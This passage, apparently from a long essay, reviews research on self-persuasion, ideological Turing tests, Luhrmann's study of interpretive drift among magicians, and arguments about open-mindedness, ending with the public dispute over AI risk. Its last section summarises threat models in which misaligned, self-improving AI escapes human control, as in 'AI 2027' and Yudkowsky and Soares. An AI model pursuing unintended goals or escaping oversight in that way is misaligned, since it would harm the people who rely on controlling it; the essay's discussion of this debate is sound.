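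Even the people who watched CNN saw only about 20 hours of it, mostly covering one month's news, whereas Collins needed years among physicists to become fluent. None of these experiments followed people through months of study, or tested whether they could describe and judge new cases as an opponent would. Brand and colleagues did use such a test, though an easy one, and found that people who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents. But they tested people only once and taught them nothing.

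Months of study might have a different effect from a few weeks of news. In Levy's model, a reader weighs new arguments by the standards she already has. Someone fluent in the other framework would also know why its adherents give a consideration so much weight, which might lead her to change how much weight she gives it. Or she might find that their weighting depends on a premise she has good reason to reject. The effect of 31 Facebook posts doesn't show which is more likely.

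Researchers could test whether studying an opposing view changes minds by recruiting people willing to do it for a year and randomly assigning half of them to wait a year before starting. They would measure everyone's beliefs at the beginning and end of the first year, use a demanding ideological Turing test to see who had become fluent, and record who dropped out. Unlike a single test, this would show how many people changed sides. The study would be expensive, and its volunteers would probably be more open-minded than most people. But both groups would be equally willing to study the opposing view, so comparing them would show what effect the studying had.

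## What arguing for the other side does to the person who argues

In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had people improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) summarises this study and a second one from 1956. The speakers' opinions moved towards the view they had defended, and moved further than those of people who only heard the speech, or who read out a prepared one and concentrated on their delivery. Changing your beliefs by producing arguments for a position is called self-persuasion. It can happen to anyone who practises for an ideological Turing test, because practising largely means producing such arguments.

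### Three explanations

Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments. On this explanation, which psychologists call biased scanning, someone defending a side looks for reasons in its favour and temporarily neglects reasons against it. Unlike a listener, a speaker can also pick the arguments he finds convincing.

Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people change their minds to reduce dissonance, the tension between thoughts that do not fit together. Someone who believes one thing and has just said the opposite has two such thoughts. A good fee for saying it reduces the tension, because it explains why he spoke. If D is the sum of the thoughts that clash with what he said and C the sum of those that justify it, the total dissonance depends on

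D / (D + C).

A larger fee raises C, so people who get a large fee should change their minds less than people who get a small one.

Festinger and Carlsmith tested this on students who had spent an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. They paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Afterwards the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had told nobody anything, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1. Recordings of the conversations showed that the $1 students had not argued more inventively or persuasively than the $20 students, so biased scanning doesn't easily explain the difference. But each group had only 20 students, after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some of the discarded students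 had refused the money or told the truth, and they may have been least likely to persuade themselves.

In the 1960s Daryl Bem offered a simpler account, in which people often infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an observer would. An observer who saw a student praise a dull task for $1 might conclude that the student had rather liked it. If the fee was $20, the observer would conclude that the student wanted the money.

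Dissonance theory and Bem's theory both explain attitude change best when people seem to have spoken freely. If a coin toss decides which side a person defends, he has a full excuse for what he says, and nobody can infer his opinion from it. Biased scanning doesn't depend on freedom of choice. The older evidence is mixed, though. *Effect of situational and personality variables on improvisation and attitude change* describes an experiment that varied how much choice people had about making a speech against their own opinion. Choice made no overall difference to how much their attitudes changed, which is a problem for dissonance theory. The experiment is also a problem for Janis and King, because people who improvised more did not change more.

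### Opinions that move before anyone argues

Merely expecting to argue for the other side can affect a person. In the main experiment of *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald 1969), 50 students said whether they preferred a general college education or one that prepared them for a career. Each then learned that they would write an essay supporting one of the two, which Greenwald had chosen arbitrarily. Before writing, they judged whether ten arguments, five for each side, were valid. They then gave their opinions again, and the experiment ended before they wrote the essays.

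Greenwald scored the judgments from −10, if a student always sided with general education, to +10, if a student always sided with specialised education.

| | Expected to defend own side | Expected to defend the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Students who preferred general education | −3.87 | 0.00 |
| Students who preferred specialised education | 4.08 | 1.70 |

Students who expected to defend their own side favoured its arguments. Those who expected to defend the other side accepted about as many arguments from each, since even the difference of 1.70 was not reliably different from zero. Students' final opinions also leaned towards the side they had expected to defend. On a 20-point scale, the difference was 3.3 points among students who had preferred general education and 1.0 among the others.

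Greenwald concluded that the assignment made students less biased, but it may instead have given them a second bias that roughly cancelled the first. Accepting three arguments from each side also doesn't show good judgment, because a student may have accepted the worst three from each.

### Debaters who do not choose their side

Competitive debaters are a good test of biased scanning because they know their side is assigned at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters at four international competitions. In each round the organisers announced a motion, and the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare for their assigned side.

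The debaters answered three kinds of question just before and just after each debate. The first was about facts that would help one side. For example, for a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, they estimated the probability that over 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. For the second, they estimated the probability that the proposing side would win at least half of the other parallel debates. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a cash prize. For the third, they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

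The table shows how far apart the two sides were.

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Chance of winning parallel debates (percentage points) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Of the six gaps, only the one in donations before the debate was too small to distinguish from chance. The gaps remained after an hour of hearing the opposing case, and none of the changes from before to after was statistically reliable. The rise in the second row is partly an artefact, because only the online tournaments repeated that question, and the gap there started at 6.9. At those tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs on the second day was still about 80% as large as it had been after the debates.

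The debaters had been listening to the other side, and at the online tournaments the number of arguments they could think of for it rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The gap in factual beliefs that went with their own politics also shrank during the debates, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this happened because many debaters were arguing against their own politics, whereas everyone was still arguing for the assigned side.

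These effects are modest. A gap of 7 points means that each side moved by about 3.5, and the average effect across the three measures was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Many debaters also drew a side they already agreed with, so the figures are not specific to people who argued against their own views. But raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference to the effects. Among more experienced debaters, the effect on beliefs about facts was about half as large, but the effect on their estimates of who would win was just as large.

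Biased scanning explains part of this. By the end of the preparation time, debaters had on average almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance statistically accounted for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in expected wins. A 1995 experiment by Babcock and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Participants read the documents of a fictitious lawsuit and negotiated over it. Those who learned which party they represented before reading disagreed more about what a fair settlement would be than those who learned it afterwards. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 2019, the effect was about half as large but still considerable.

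### Students who pose as their opponents

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, combined self-persuasion with an ITT. The participants were 203 students at an American university who were for or against a policy on a subject such as abortion, Covid masks or transgender athletes. About half had to argue for the opposite position. In 2023, 151 students prepared for 25 minutes and then debated for another 25 in an anonymous chat. In 2024, 52 students only wrote a statement. Other students judged which of two people had argued better and which was pretending. To win the main bonus, a student had to seem sincere and more convincing than the other person.

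The researchers measured each student's position on the policy before the session, right after it and two to six weeks later. They also measured warmth towards people on each side of the issue and used the lower of the two ratings. The table gives the average changes, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean movement away from the student's original position, or more warmth.

| | Students (at follow-up) | Position, at once | Position, follow-up | Warmth, at once | Warmth, follow-up |
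|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, opposite side | 25 (13) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Writing, own side | 27 (14) | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Debate, opposite side | 75 (46) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Debate, own side | 76 (45) | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

(The abstract gives 0.51 for the debaters' immediate change of position, but the results section and the full statistical model both give 0.61.)

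Students who argued the opposite side moved towards it, and most of the movement was still there weeks later. They didn't necessarily change sides, since going from "strongly agree" to "agree" counted as movement, and at follow-up a little under half of them had moved at all. Some movement would also be likely without any treatment, because the study excluded neutral people, and people at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. But students who wrote for their own side hardly moved, so this can't be the main explanation for the writers.

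The result for debate is less clear, because students who argued for their own side also shifted their views. At follow-up, the difference between them and the students who had argued the opposite side was no longer reliable. Gamba and colleagues point out that the students who argued for their own side had heard the opposing case from their partners. The researchers had paired students who agreed with each other and had one switch sides, so these partners were all arguing against their own views.

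Animosity fell immediately both in students who wrote in favor of the opposite side and in those who debated for it, but at follow-up only the debaters still felt warmer. Gamba and colleagues take this as a sign that lasting goodwill needs a live exchange. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only 13 writers and the difference between the two groups at follow-up was not statistically reliable. The groups were also made up of different students and took part a year apart, so something other than the debate might explain the difference.

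### Does the imitation have to be good?

Gamba and colleagues found that students whom the judges picked as more convincing, or as sincere, did not change their views more than the rest. Those picked as both changed slightly less at first, by 0.28 standard deviations, but this difference was not reliable at follow-up. If people change their minds because they come to understand the other side, the students who imitated it best should have changed most.

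This suggests that the work of arguing changes people's opinions, whether or not they argue well. Greenwald's result supports this, since his students changed their opinions without writing anything. But the test of skill was weak. To get enough data, Gamba and colleagues pooled all four groups, so many of the "sincere" students were stating their own opinions, which takes no skill at imitation. The judges were other students reading short texts, and in Mastroianni's study such readers could not tell real partisans from impostors. If these judges were mostly guessing, their verdicts could not have predicted anything, even if understanding matters a great deal.

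Either way, a change of opinion is poor evidence of fluency. These students shifted their opinions after less than an hour's work, without anyone teaching them how their opponents think. The experiments on imagining an opponent's reasons, in which people who pictured the opponent's life became less receptive, also suggest that people are often persuaded by arguments their opponents would not give.

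### How far these results reach

Participants may report the change they think the researchers want, which is known as a *demand effect*. Greenwald suspected this in a preliminary experiment and rewrote the instructions to stress objective judgment. The effect on how students judged the arguments weakened but did not disappear. Only 19% of the debaters guessed anything like the purpose of their study, and excluding them did not shrink the effect. In the experiment that varied choice, people with little need for approval changed *more* than others, both immediately and two weeks later, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to please. Demand effects are a bigger concern for Gamba's students, who answered the same question about their position before the session, usually a week or two earlier, and again right after an exercise with an obvious purpose. Many still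 gave a different answer from their first one weeks later, which is some evidence against a demand effect, though some may have wanted to stay consistent with their most recent answer.

Gamba and colleagues accepted only students who were willing to discuss the issue, and note that such people are at least open to changing their minds. Of these students, 60% were liberals and 10% conservatives. Debaters, too, choose to spend their weekends defending whatever side they draw. These studies therefore don't show what the exercise would do to a person who finds it repugnant.

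Few people have a settled opinion about a survey on the Schengen area, so it's not surprising that 15 minutes of preparation can shift their guess. The effect is harder to predict on issues that matter more to people. Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, points out that dissonance theory and its rivals make competing predictions about how an issue's importance affects the persuasive advantage of arguing for a view over passively hearing the case for it. Gamba's students did change their views on policies that many people care about, such as abortion laws, but each policy is a single question. A student can become less sure about a mask mandate without changing any of the beliefs about freedom and government that led her to oppose it. No one in these experiments argued from within a rival framework for more than an hour or so.

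Gamba's students could use language models to prepare, and some did. If Janis and King were right, a student who pastes in a model's arguments should change his views less than one who thinks up his own, because his role is closer to a listener's. Gamba and colleagues did not compare the two. They suggest that models could play the opponent in future versions, which would make the exercise easy enough to repeat for months.

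*Accuracy.* Gamba and colleagues did not measure whether students' new positions were better founded than their old ones, and on a question such as abortion it's hard to see how they could have. The debaters' factual questions did have right answers. Before the online debates, adjudicators, who had no side to defend, answered them well enough to win the prize 69% of the time, compared with about 65% for the debaters. The adjudicators may simply have known more, since a shift of three or four points costs very little accuracy. But the prize rule also allows a humbler comparison. The chance of winning was

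1 − (R − r/100)²,

where r is the probability a debater reported, in per cent, and R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Anyone who answered 50% to every question would have won 75% of the time, more often than either group.

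## When a change of mind through immersion is unwarranted

Students assigned a side to argue tend to move towards it within an hour, whether or not it is right. The American anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann (1989), in *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft*, described a slower change. She had moved to London in 1983 to study educated people, many of them once sceptical, who had come to believe in ritual magic. According to The New York Review of Books, they included teachers, secretaries, a nurse, an electrician, a lawyer and a rather high proportion of people who worked with computers. Luhrmann joined their groups and called what happened to them *interpretive drift*, a slow, often unnoticed shift from one way of explaining events to another.

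### How magic becomes convincing

Newcomers first learn what to notice. After a ritual to do with water, they look out for water over the next few days. Then they learn to explain what they notice. If a pipe bursts or a friend cries, they connect it with the ritual, though they would once have called it a coincidence. They may even conclude that a fertility spell for Mary worked on Joan, who was standing next to her. They also remember successes better than failures.

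It's easy to underestimate how often such rituals will seem to work. Suppose that ten different events would count as a success, and that each has a one in ten chance of happening anyway in a given week. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

About two rituals in three will then succeed within a week, even if magic does nothing.

Practice also changes what people experience. In a memoir, *magic* (2011), Luhrmann recalls training her imagination for half an hour a day over nine months. In one exercise she looked round a room, shut her eyes, rebuilt the room in her mind and then checked for mistakes. Her mental images grew sharper. One morning, after reading late into the night about Arthurian Britain, she woke and saw six druids beckoning at her window. They vanished as she jumped out of bed, and she didn't think they had been there in the flesh. But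 the magicians talked of other "planes" on which things happen, so a believer could have said the druids were on one of those.

By this time the theory has begun to look convincing. *Rebecca Fox on… Interpretive Drift*, an illustrated summary, describes a final stage in which people re-examine the idea through their new frame and find that it holds up. They have already learned to count events such as burst pipes as evidence, so this second look is not an independent check, though it may feel like one. The stages are less separate in life than in the summary. *Coming Home or Drifting Away* (Mayer and Gründer, 2010) quotes Luhrmann as saying that ideas and experiences change together, in a "ragged co-evolution".

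Luhrmann later tested part of this account on American Christians. *On Anthropological Findings* describes how she and her colleagues randomly assigned over a hundred people to practise prayer or to hear lectures on the gospels. Those who practised prayer reported more vivid mental images and more unusual sensory experiences, and they felt God's presence more. So the practice itself can produce these experiences, not just the disposition of the people who take it up.

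### Why Luhrmann did not become a witch

Luhrmann wrote in the 1989 book, "I never have and do not now 'believe' in magic." Yet she called herself "hooked" and said that rituals left her feeling "vital and electric", according to a review that The American Conservative's *Do Ideas Create Realities?* reprints in part. She said she held back because she "stood to lose credibility and career by adherence".

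Some of her critics argued that if interpretive drift were real, she should have become a believer herself. Mayer and Gründer reply that she never said it happens to everyone. Other anthropologists' experiences support this. Fiona Bowie, in *Belief or Experience?*, describes how Paul Stoller trained as a sorcerer in Niger, came to believe in his own powers and those of others, and fled the country because he feared a sorcerer he had once angered. Jeanne Favret-Saada also sought training, with an "unwitcher" in Normandy, but later explained witchcraft as an institution that helped heirs take control of family property.

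The American Conservative objects that the harm to Luhrmann's career is hardly a case against the witches. This is correct because she would have faced the same harm if magic worked. A better reason to reject magic would have been that the spells worked no more often than chance. But the objection applies equally to the magicians, since their rituals would have been just as exciting if magic did not work.

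### A test of warrant

Coming to believe a view after immersion is evidence for it only so far as immersion convinces people more often when the view is true. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(convinced if true) / P(convinced if false)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose a woman gives a view a 10% chance of being true before she spends a year among its adherents. Suppose also that such a year would have an 80% chance of convincing her if the view is true, and a 70% chance if it is false. If she comes out convinced, the odds should be

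1/9 × 80/70 = 8/63,

which is a probability of 8/71, or about 11%.

The probability is still only 11%, even if she now feels certain. Of a thousand views that were as unlikely as this one before immersion, 100 would be true and 900 false. Immersion would convince her of 80 true ones and 630 false ones, and she would feel much the same about all 710. To justify even a 50% probability, immersion would have to be nine times as likely to convince her of a true view as of a false one. Her certainty is further evidence only if she tends to feel surer of the true views than of the false ones.

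Nobody has measured these rates for a whole framework, so the 80% and 70% are only illustrative, but comparing rival groups gives some idea of the second figure. The Christians Luhrmann studied came to feel God's presence through practice, and some of the magicians she studied saw the Goddess. If the two groups' beliefs can't both be true, similar training gave at least one group powerful experiences supporting a false belief. Luhrmann also found that people who easily become absorbed in their imagination were more likely to experience a back-and-forth conversation with God. The more conviction depends on such traits, the less it can depend on whether the view is true.

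The test also applies to the beliefs a person starts with. Someone who grew up among atheists has spent decades immersed in atheism, and the initial 10% may partly reflect that. This is a good reason to be less confident in the old view, but it doesn't support the new one in particular. A person who discounts the effects of both immersions has to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on either.

### The arguments a convert has learned

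A convert could fairly object that the test leaves out most of what she has learned. After a year among Galileo's followers, she might feel that he was right, but she would also know his rule for how balls roll down slopes and could test it herself. If she weighs such reasons directly, she should use them in place of the odds test, because her conviction is just the effect of reasons she has already counted.

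Immersion may change how a person weighs evidence. A magician can list his successful rituals, and each may be a real event that he reports honestly, but he now counts a friend's tears as a success, which he wouldn't have done before. He can't discover the change by going over the list again, because he will judge each item by the same new standard.

Some trained perceptions are accurate, though. Medical students also spend months among people who see patterns that outsiders can't, and they learn to find a tumour in what used to look like a grey blur. But a pathologist can examine the tissue and tell them when they are wrong, whereas only another magician could say whether a burst pipe counted.

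This creates a difficulty for MacIntyre, who wanted the people who judge between two traditions to be fluent in both. An outsider may not know enough to weigh the evidence, while a fluent person's judgement may have changed in the course of learning. Where a framework makes predictions, the fluent person can state them in advance, in words an outsider understands, and the outsider can check whether they come true. Moral frameworks often make no such predictions, so people who drift into one have less protection against changing their minds without good reason.

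### Should people refuse to listen?

If learning a view can make it convincing without making it any more likely to be true, perhaps people should avoid some views altogether. A puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which Gilbert Harman published in 1973, seems to show that they may ignore all evidence against anything they know. Here it is with the example of President Kennedy's assassination:

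1. I know that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone.
2. Any evidence that he had help is therefore misleading, since it supports something false.
3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
4. So I should disregard any evidence that he had help, even before I see it.

This is the dogmatism paradox. Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would let people hold on to a belief whatever evidence turned up. Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If someone produced a recording of Oswald taking orders, I might no longer know that he acted alone, and then I would no longer know that the recording was misleading. This explains why people can't ignore evidence once they have it, but not why they should go looking for it.

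Jeremy Fantl accepts the dogmatist's conclusion for some beliefs, including controversial ones. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), he argues that you can still know something after meeting a counterargument whose every step seems compelling, even if you have spent some time on it and can't find a flaw. For example, the ancient philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, and people who can't say what is wrong with his arguments still know that things move. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies* (2024), Fantl explains that being open-minded towards an argument means being willing to become less confident if you can't fault it. He says you shouldn't be open-minded towards an argument you know is misleading.

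Fantl thinks this is easier for amateurs, because they should expect to meet clever arguments they can't fault. The odds test shows why. A sound argument has no flaw to find. Suppose an amateur also fails to find the flaw in 90% of unsound arguments. Finding no flaw then multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. For an expert who misses the flaw in only 5% of unsound arguments, it multiplies the odds by 1/0.05, or 20.

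The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* objects that an amateur who can't judge arguments against the consensus on climate change can't judge the arguments for it either. The reviewer imagines an expert and a novice who know the same thing and meet an argument that neither can fault. On Fantl's view, the expert might lose her knowledge while the novice keeps his, even though he can see that she has changed her mind. The reviewer thinks the novice's real protection is knowing what the experts think. The reviewer also objects that Fantl's principle encourages people to "get knowledge and then hide". On that principle, someone who knows that Washington was the first US president, and hears that historians are about to deny it on television, should change the channel.

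Fantl admits that his advice is complete only for people who can tell whether they know something. This is a serious limitation after immersion, because a convinced magician will think he knows that magic works and may dismiss sceptics on Fantl's principle. He would not accept the reply that he doesn't know it.

Fantl does allow people to engage with a rival argument closed-mindedly, with no willingness to be persuaded, in order to understand the person who believes it. This comes close to being fluent in a view without believing it. But he warns that people who do this may deceive the other person by hiding their attitude, or seem condescending by revealing it. Luhrmann ran into the first problem. She had told the magicians about her research, but they tended to forget it, and after her book came out some accused her of pretence and betrayal.

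### When every argument sounds right

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion from his own reading. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) begins with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find job candidates with the basic skill of believing arguments, which meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if they disliked it. Alexander thought most people were wise to lack this skill.

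When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that historians had misdated ancient Egypt by centuries. Velikovsky seemed obviously right until Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously right. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and changed his mind again. He finally stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive and contradicted one another. He concluded that in ancient history a false argument would convince him about as often as a true one. The two probabilities in the odds test are then equal, so being convinced should not change the odds. He therefore ignored his own reactions and accepted what most archaeologists believed.

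This advice is sensible for Egyptian dates, but it works only when people agree on who the experts are, and in a dispute between frameworks they often don't. A magician would name other magicians as the experts, arguing that nobody else has done the training. And if everyone followed the advice, nobody would correct the experts. Alexander recognised this and was glad that some people take strange arguments seriously, though he thought they were also more likely to become cranks or terrorists. He still trusted his own reasoning on most subjects, except when faced with notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about.

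### The case for listening

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who refuse to hear an opinion because they are sure it is false assume they are infallible. He thought we have no better ground for confidence in a belief than a standing invitation to everyone to prove it wrong. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote. He also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, not only from their own teachers.

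Later philosophers have added other reasons, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists as the nature of argument, the good results of engaging, and respect for the other person. Mill's reason seems the best answer to Fantl, because people who hold a false belief usually feel they know it is true, and may discover their mistake only by listening.

Mill's remedy depends on listeners being more likely to reach true beliefs than false ones. That was not the case for Alexander when he read Velikovsky. Interpretive drift also starts with hearing a view from earnest believers, though Mill was thinking of people who hear both sides, not of someone who joins a coven.

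Much of this disagreement is about how well people can tell good arguments from bad ones, which varies with the subject. Mill's advice suits questions where mistakes eventually come to light, as they did in the physics of falling bodies, while Alexander's suits a layman facing a single clever book. Neither suits a person who wants to become fluent in a rival moral or political view, because mistakes there may never come to light and the two sides trust different experts. That person can still learn the view, as Evans-Pritchard did when he ran his household by the poison oracle, but should not treat the fact that it feels natural as a reason to adopt it.

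### Safeguards

*Writing down beliefs and reasons beforehand.* People remember their old opinions poorly after changing their minds. In a 1973 experiment, George Goethals and Richard Reckman had high-school students discuss the busing of pupils for racial integration with someone who argued persuasively against their view. The students changed their minds, then remembered their earlier opinions as having been much closer to their new ones than they were. Converts to modern paganism often say that they had always been pagans and were "coming home". Mayer and Gründer suggest that these converts may have learned this story from other pagans and read it back into their past. They also quote a young woman who had written down everything she believed before she found a book on witchcraft in which "everything fit". If she kept the list, she could use it to check whether she had already held the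 beliefs she found in the book.

A useful record would also specify in advance what will count as evidence. If a magician writes down before a water ritual that a pipe will burst within a week, a friend's tears can't later be counted as a success. In the example with ten possible events, committing to one beforehand cuts the chance of a lucky success from 65% to 10%. The evidence shows that memory is a poor substitute for a record, but it doesn't show that keeping a record prevents drift.

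In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers. Later they showed them one of their own explanations as if someone else had written it. Of those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad. People evidently judge an argument more strictly when they think it isn't theirs, which is a good reason for someone who has changed their mind through immersion to show their argument to a person who hasn't gone through the same immersion. A checker who is hostile to the view may reject everything, so it would help to have two checkers with different starting opinions. The study used short logic problems, and nobody has run the same test on converts.

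Waiting before acting on a new belief gives people time to find mistakes before they give up a job or a marriage for it. It's less clear that waiting corrects the belief. Students who had argued for the other side still held much of their new position weeks later. Bowie also describes John Messenger and his wife, who came to believe in a leprechaun while doing fieldwork in Ireland. When they went home to the United States, they thought he had come too, and blamed him for running baths and turning on lights. Home isn't a neutral place to wait, either. James Clifton saw a huge eagle fly at his face when he met a Potawatomi sorcerer, and later explained it by the heat, the glare and his own nerves. He was probably right, but someone back among sceptical colleagues is likely to reach that explanation whether or not it's true.

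Spending equal time in both views is meant to make familiarity favour both sides equally, and so cancel out. No one seems to have tested this for long immersion, and it is hard to do fairly, since people have usually lived with their own view for decades. Even if it worked, it might pull people towards the middle when one view is far better supported. Alexander's accidental method looks more useful. Someone who spends a month on each of several views that can't all be true, and finds each convincing in turn, has learned roughly how likely they are to be convinced by a false view, which is the bottom half of the odds test.

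## Fluency across the dispute over AI risk

People who argue about the dangers of advanced AI have debated each other in public for years, and some have recorded how their views changed. Many belong to one of two camps. One camp expects that unless companies slow down or stop, they will build AI far more capable than any human, probably with catastrophic results. The other expects AI to change society about as fast as electricity or the internet did, with dangers that people can manage as they arise.

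### Two views of where AI is going

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the first view most starkly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that if anyone builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everybody on the planet dies. Sigal Samuel summarises the reasoning in the Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. Companies make a language model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, rather than assembling it from parts they understand, as they would a television, and nobody can explain exactly how the numbers inside it produce its answers. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence the goals people want it to have, though they think it is possible in principle. Yudkowsky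 puts the odds of disaster at 99.5% and Soares at over 95%.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is less certain and says more about speed. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect companies to automate AI research, after which each generation of AI would help build a better one faster than people could, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they chose to tell a detailed story even though the detail made it less likely. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control to misaligned AIs, which have goals that people did not intend, unless the companies slow down substantially. He doesn't think it likely that everyone will be dead within a couple of years.

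The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the second view its name in "AI as Normal Technology", also from April 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they restate it as a claim about causes. Before a new capability affects society, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. The last step can take decades. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. They conclude that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities improve quickly, and that people will have many chances to limit the risks. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial.

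### Do the two camps speak different languages?

Both camps have described their dispute in terms Kuhn would have recognised. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic" and offers the group's entire body of work as its strongest answer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the assumptions, vocabulary and standards of each worldview reinforce each other, which makes it hard for the two sides to communicate. But camps with different worldviews are incommensurable in the later Kuhn's sense only if some of their statements have no exact translation. Four of their words are worth checking for this problem.

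*Intelligence.* Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. Scott Alexander, the blogger once convinced by Velikovsky, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, which they don't regard as biological. Suppose a model forecasts elections better than anyone working alone, but no better than a team of experts with simple software. Someone who compares it with the unaided brain would call it superhuman, but Narayanan and Kapoor would not. The two sides use the word differently, but they can get round this by saying which humans they mean.

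*Superintelligence.* This term is harder to translate. Narayanan and Kapoor call the idea incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Yet *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a debate between Lifland and Kapoor, says that they don't necessarily rule out superintelligent models, only their arrival within a few years. The confusion comes from a disagreement about what artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, is a property of. This disagreement is the best candidate for a Kuhnian clash. *AI 2027* treats AGI as something a laboratory could build and release afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment, rather as weight depends on both a stone and the planet it is on. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether a system is an AGI before anyone has used it in the world.

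Both camps seem to mean the same thing by *control*, that people can limit what an AI does, but they disagree about the facts. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can do this without first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to act on human values. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but predicts that such methods will fail as AIs become superhuman.

*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a forum post, complains that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI, which sounds a lot like human-level AI. For Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors, AI stops being normal at about the point where it matches top humans at everything. For Narayanan and Kapoor, AI that reached this point slowly might still be normal. The two classifications seem to cut across each other, which Kuhn's no-overlap principle would forbid within one lexicon.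 But Narayanan and Kapoor say they are recommending that people treat AI the way they treat other powerful technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, so "normal" isn't really a kind term.

So most of the dispute takes place in a shared language. Kuhn's earlier, looser idea from 1962 fits it better, because the camps disagree about what counts as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they expect slow effects however fast capabilities improve. They were equally unimpressed by readers who adopted their view in 2025 because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. These readers had accepted the conclusion without understanding the reasons for it. *AI 2027*, however, treats progress in capabilities as some of the most important evidence, because it expects self-improving AI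 to overcome the obstacles.

Samuel compares the two views to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, which Kuhn also used. She was trained in philosophy and can usually hold an argument and its counterargument side by side, but she found it hard to take both of these views seriously at once. She took this as a clue that she was comparing worldviews rather than arguments. Her difficulty is weak evidence of that, for the same reason that Kuhn's jaw dropping was weak evidence that he had understood Aristotle. Her title also overstates the contrast, because a worldview can contain arguments, and the argument about how companies train AI has premises that a critic can attack one at a time.

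Some critics who know the book well make a better version of her complaint. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables, spend a third of the book on a story about a fictional AI called Sable, and never state their premises clearly. This may be a fair criticism of the book, but it does not apply to the whole camp, since *AI 2027* gives dates for its predictions.

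### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The nearest thing to a controlled test took place in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4 came out. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts on AI and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, had disagreed about the risk of extinction and failed to persuade each other. Readers suggested that the two groups had not understood each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed.

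Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, met eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and questioned experts in three seminars. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

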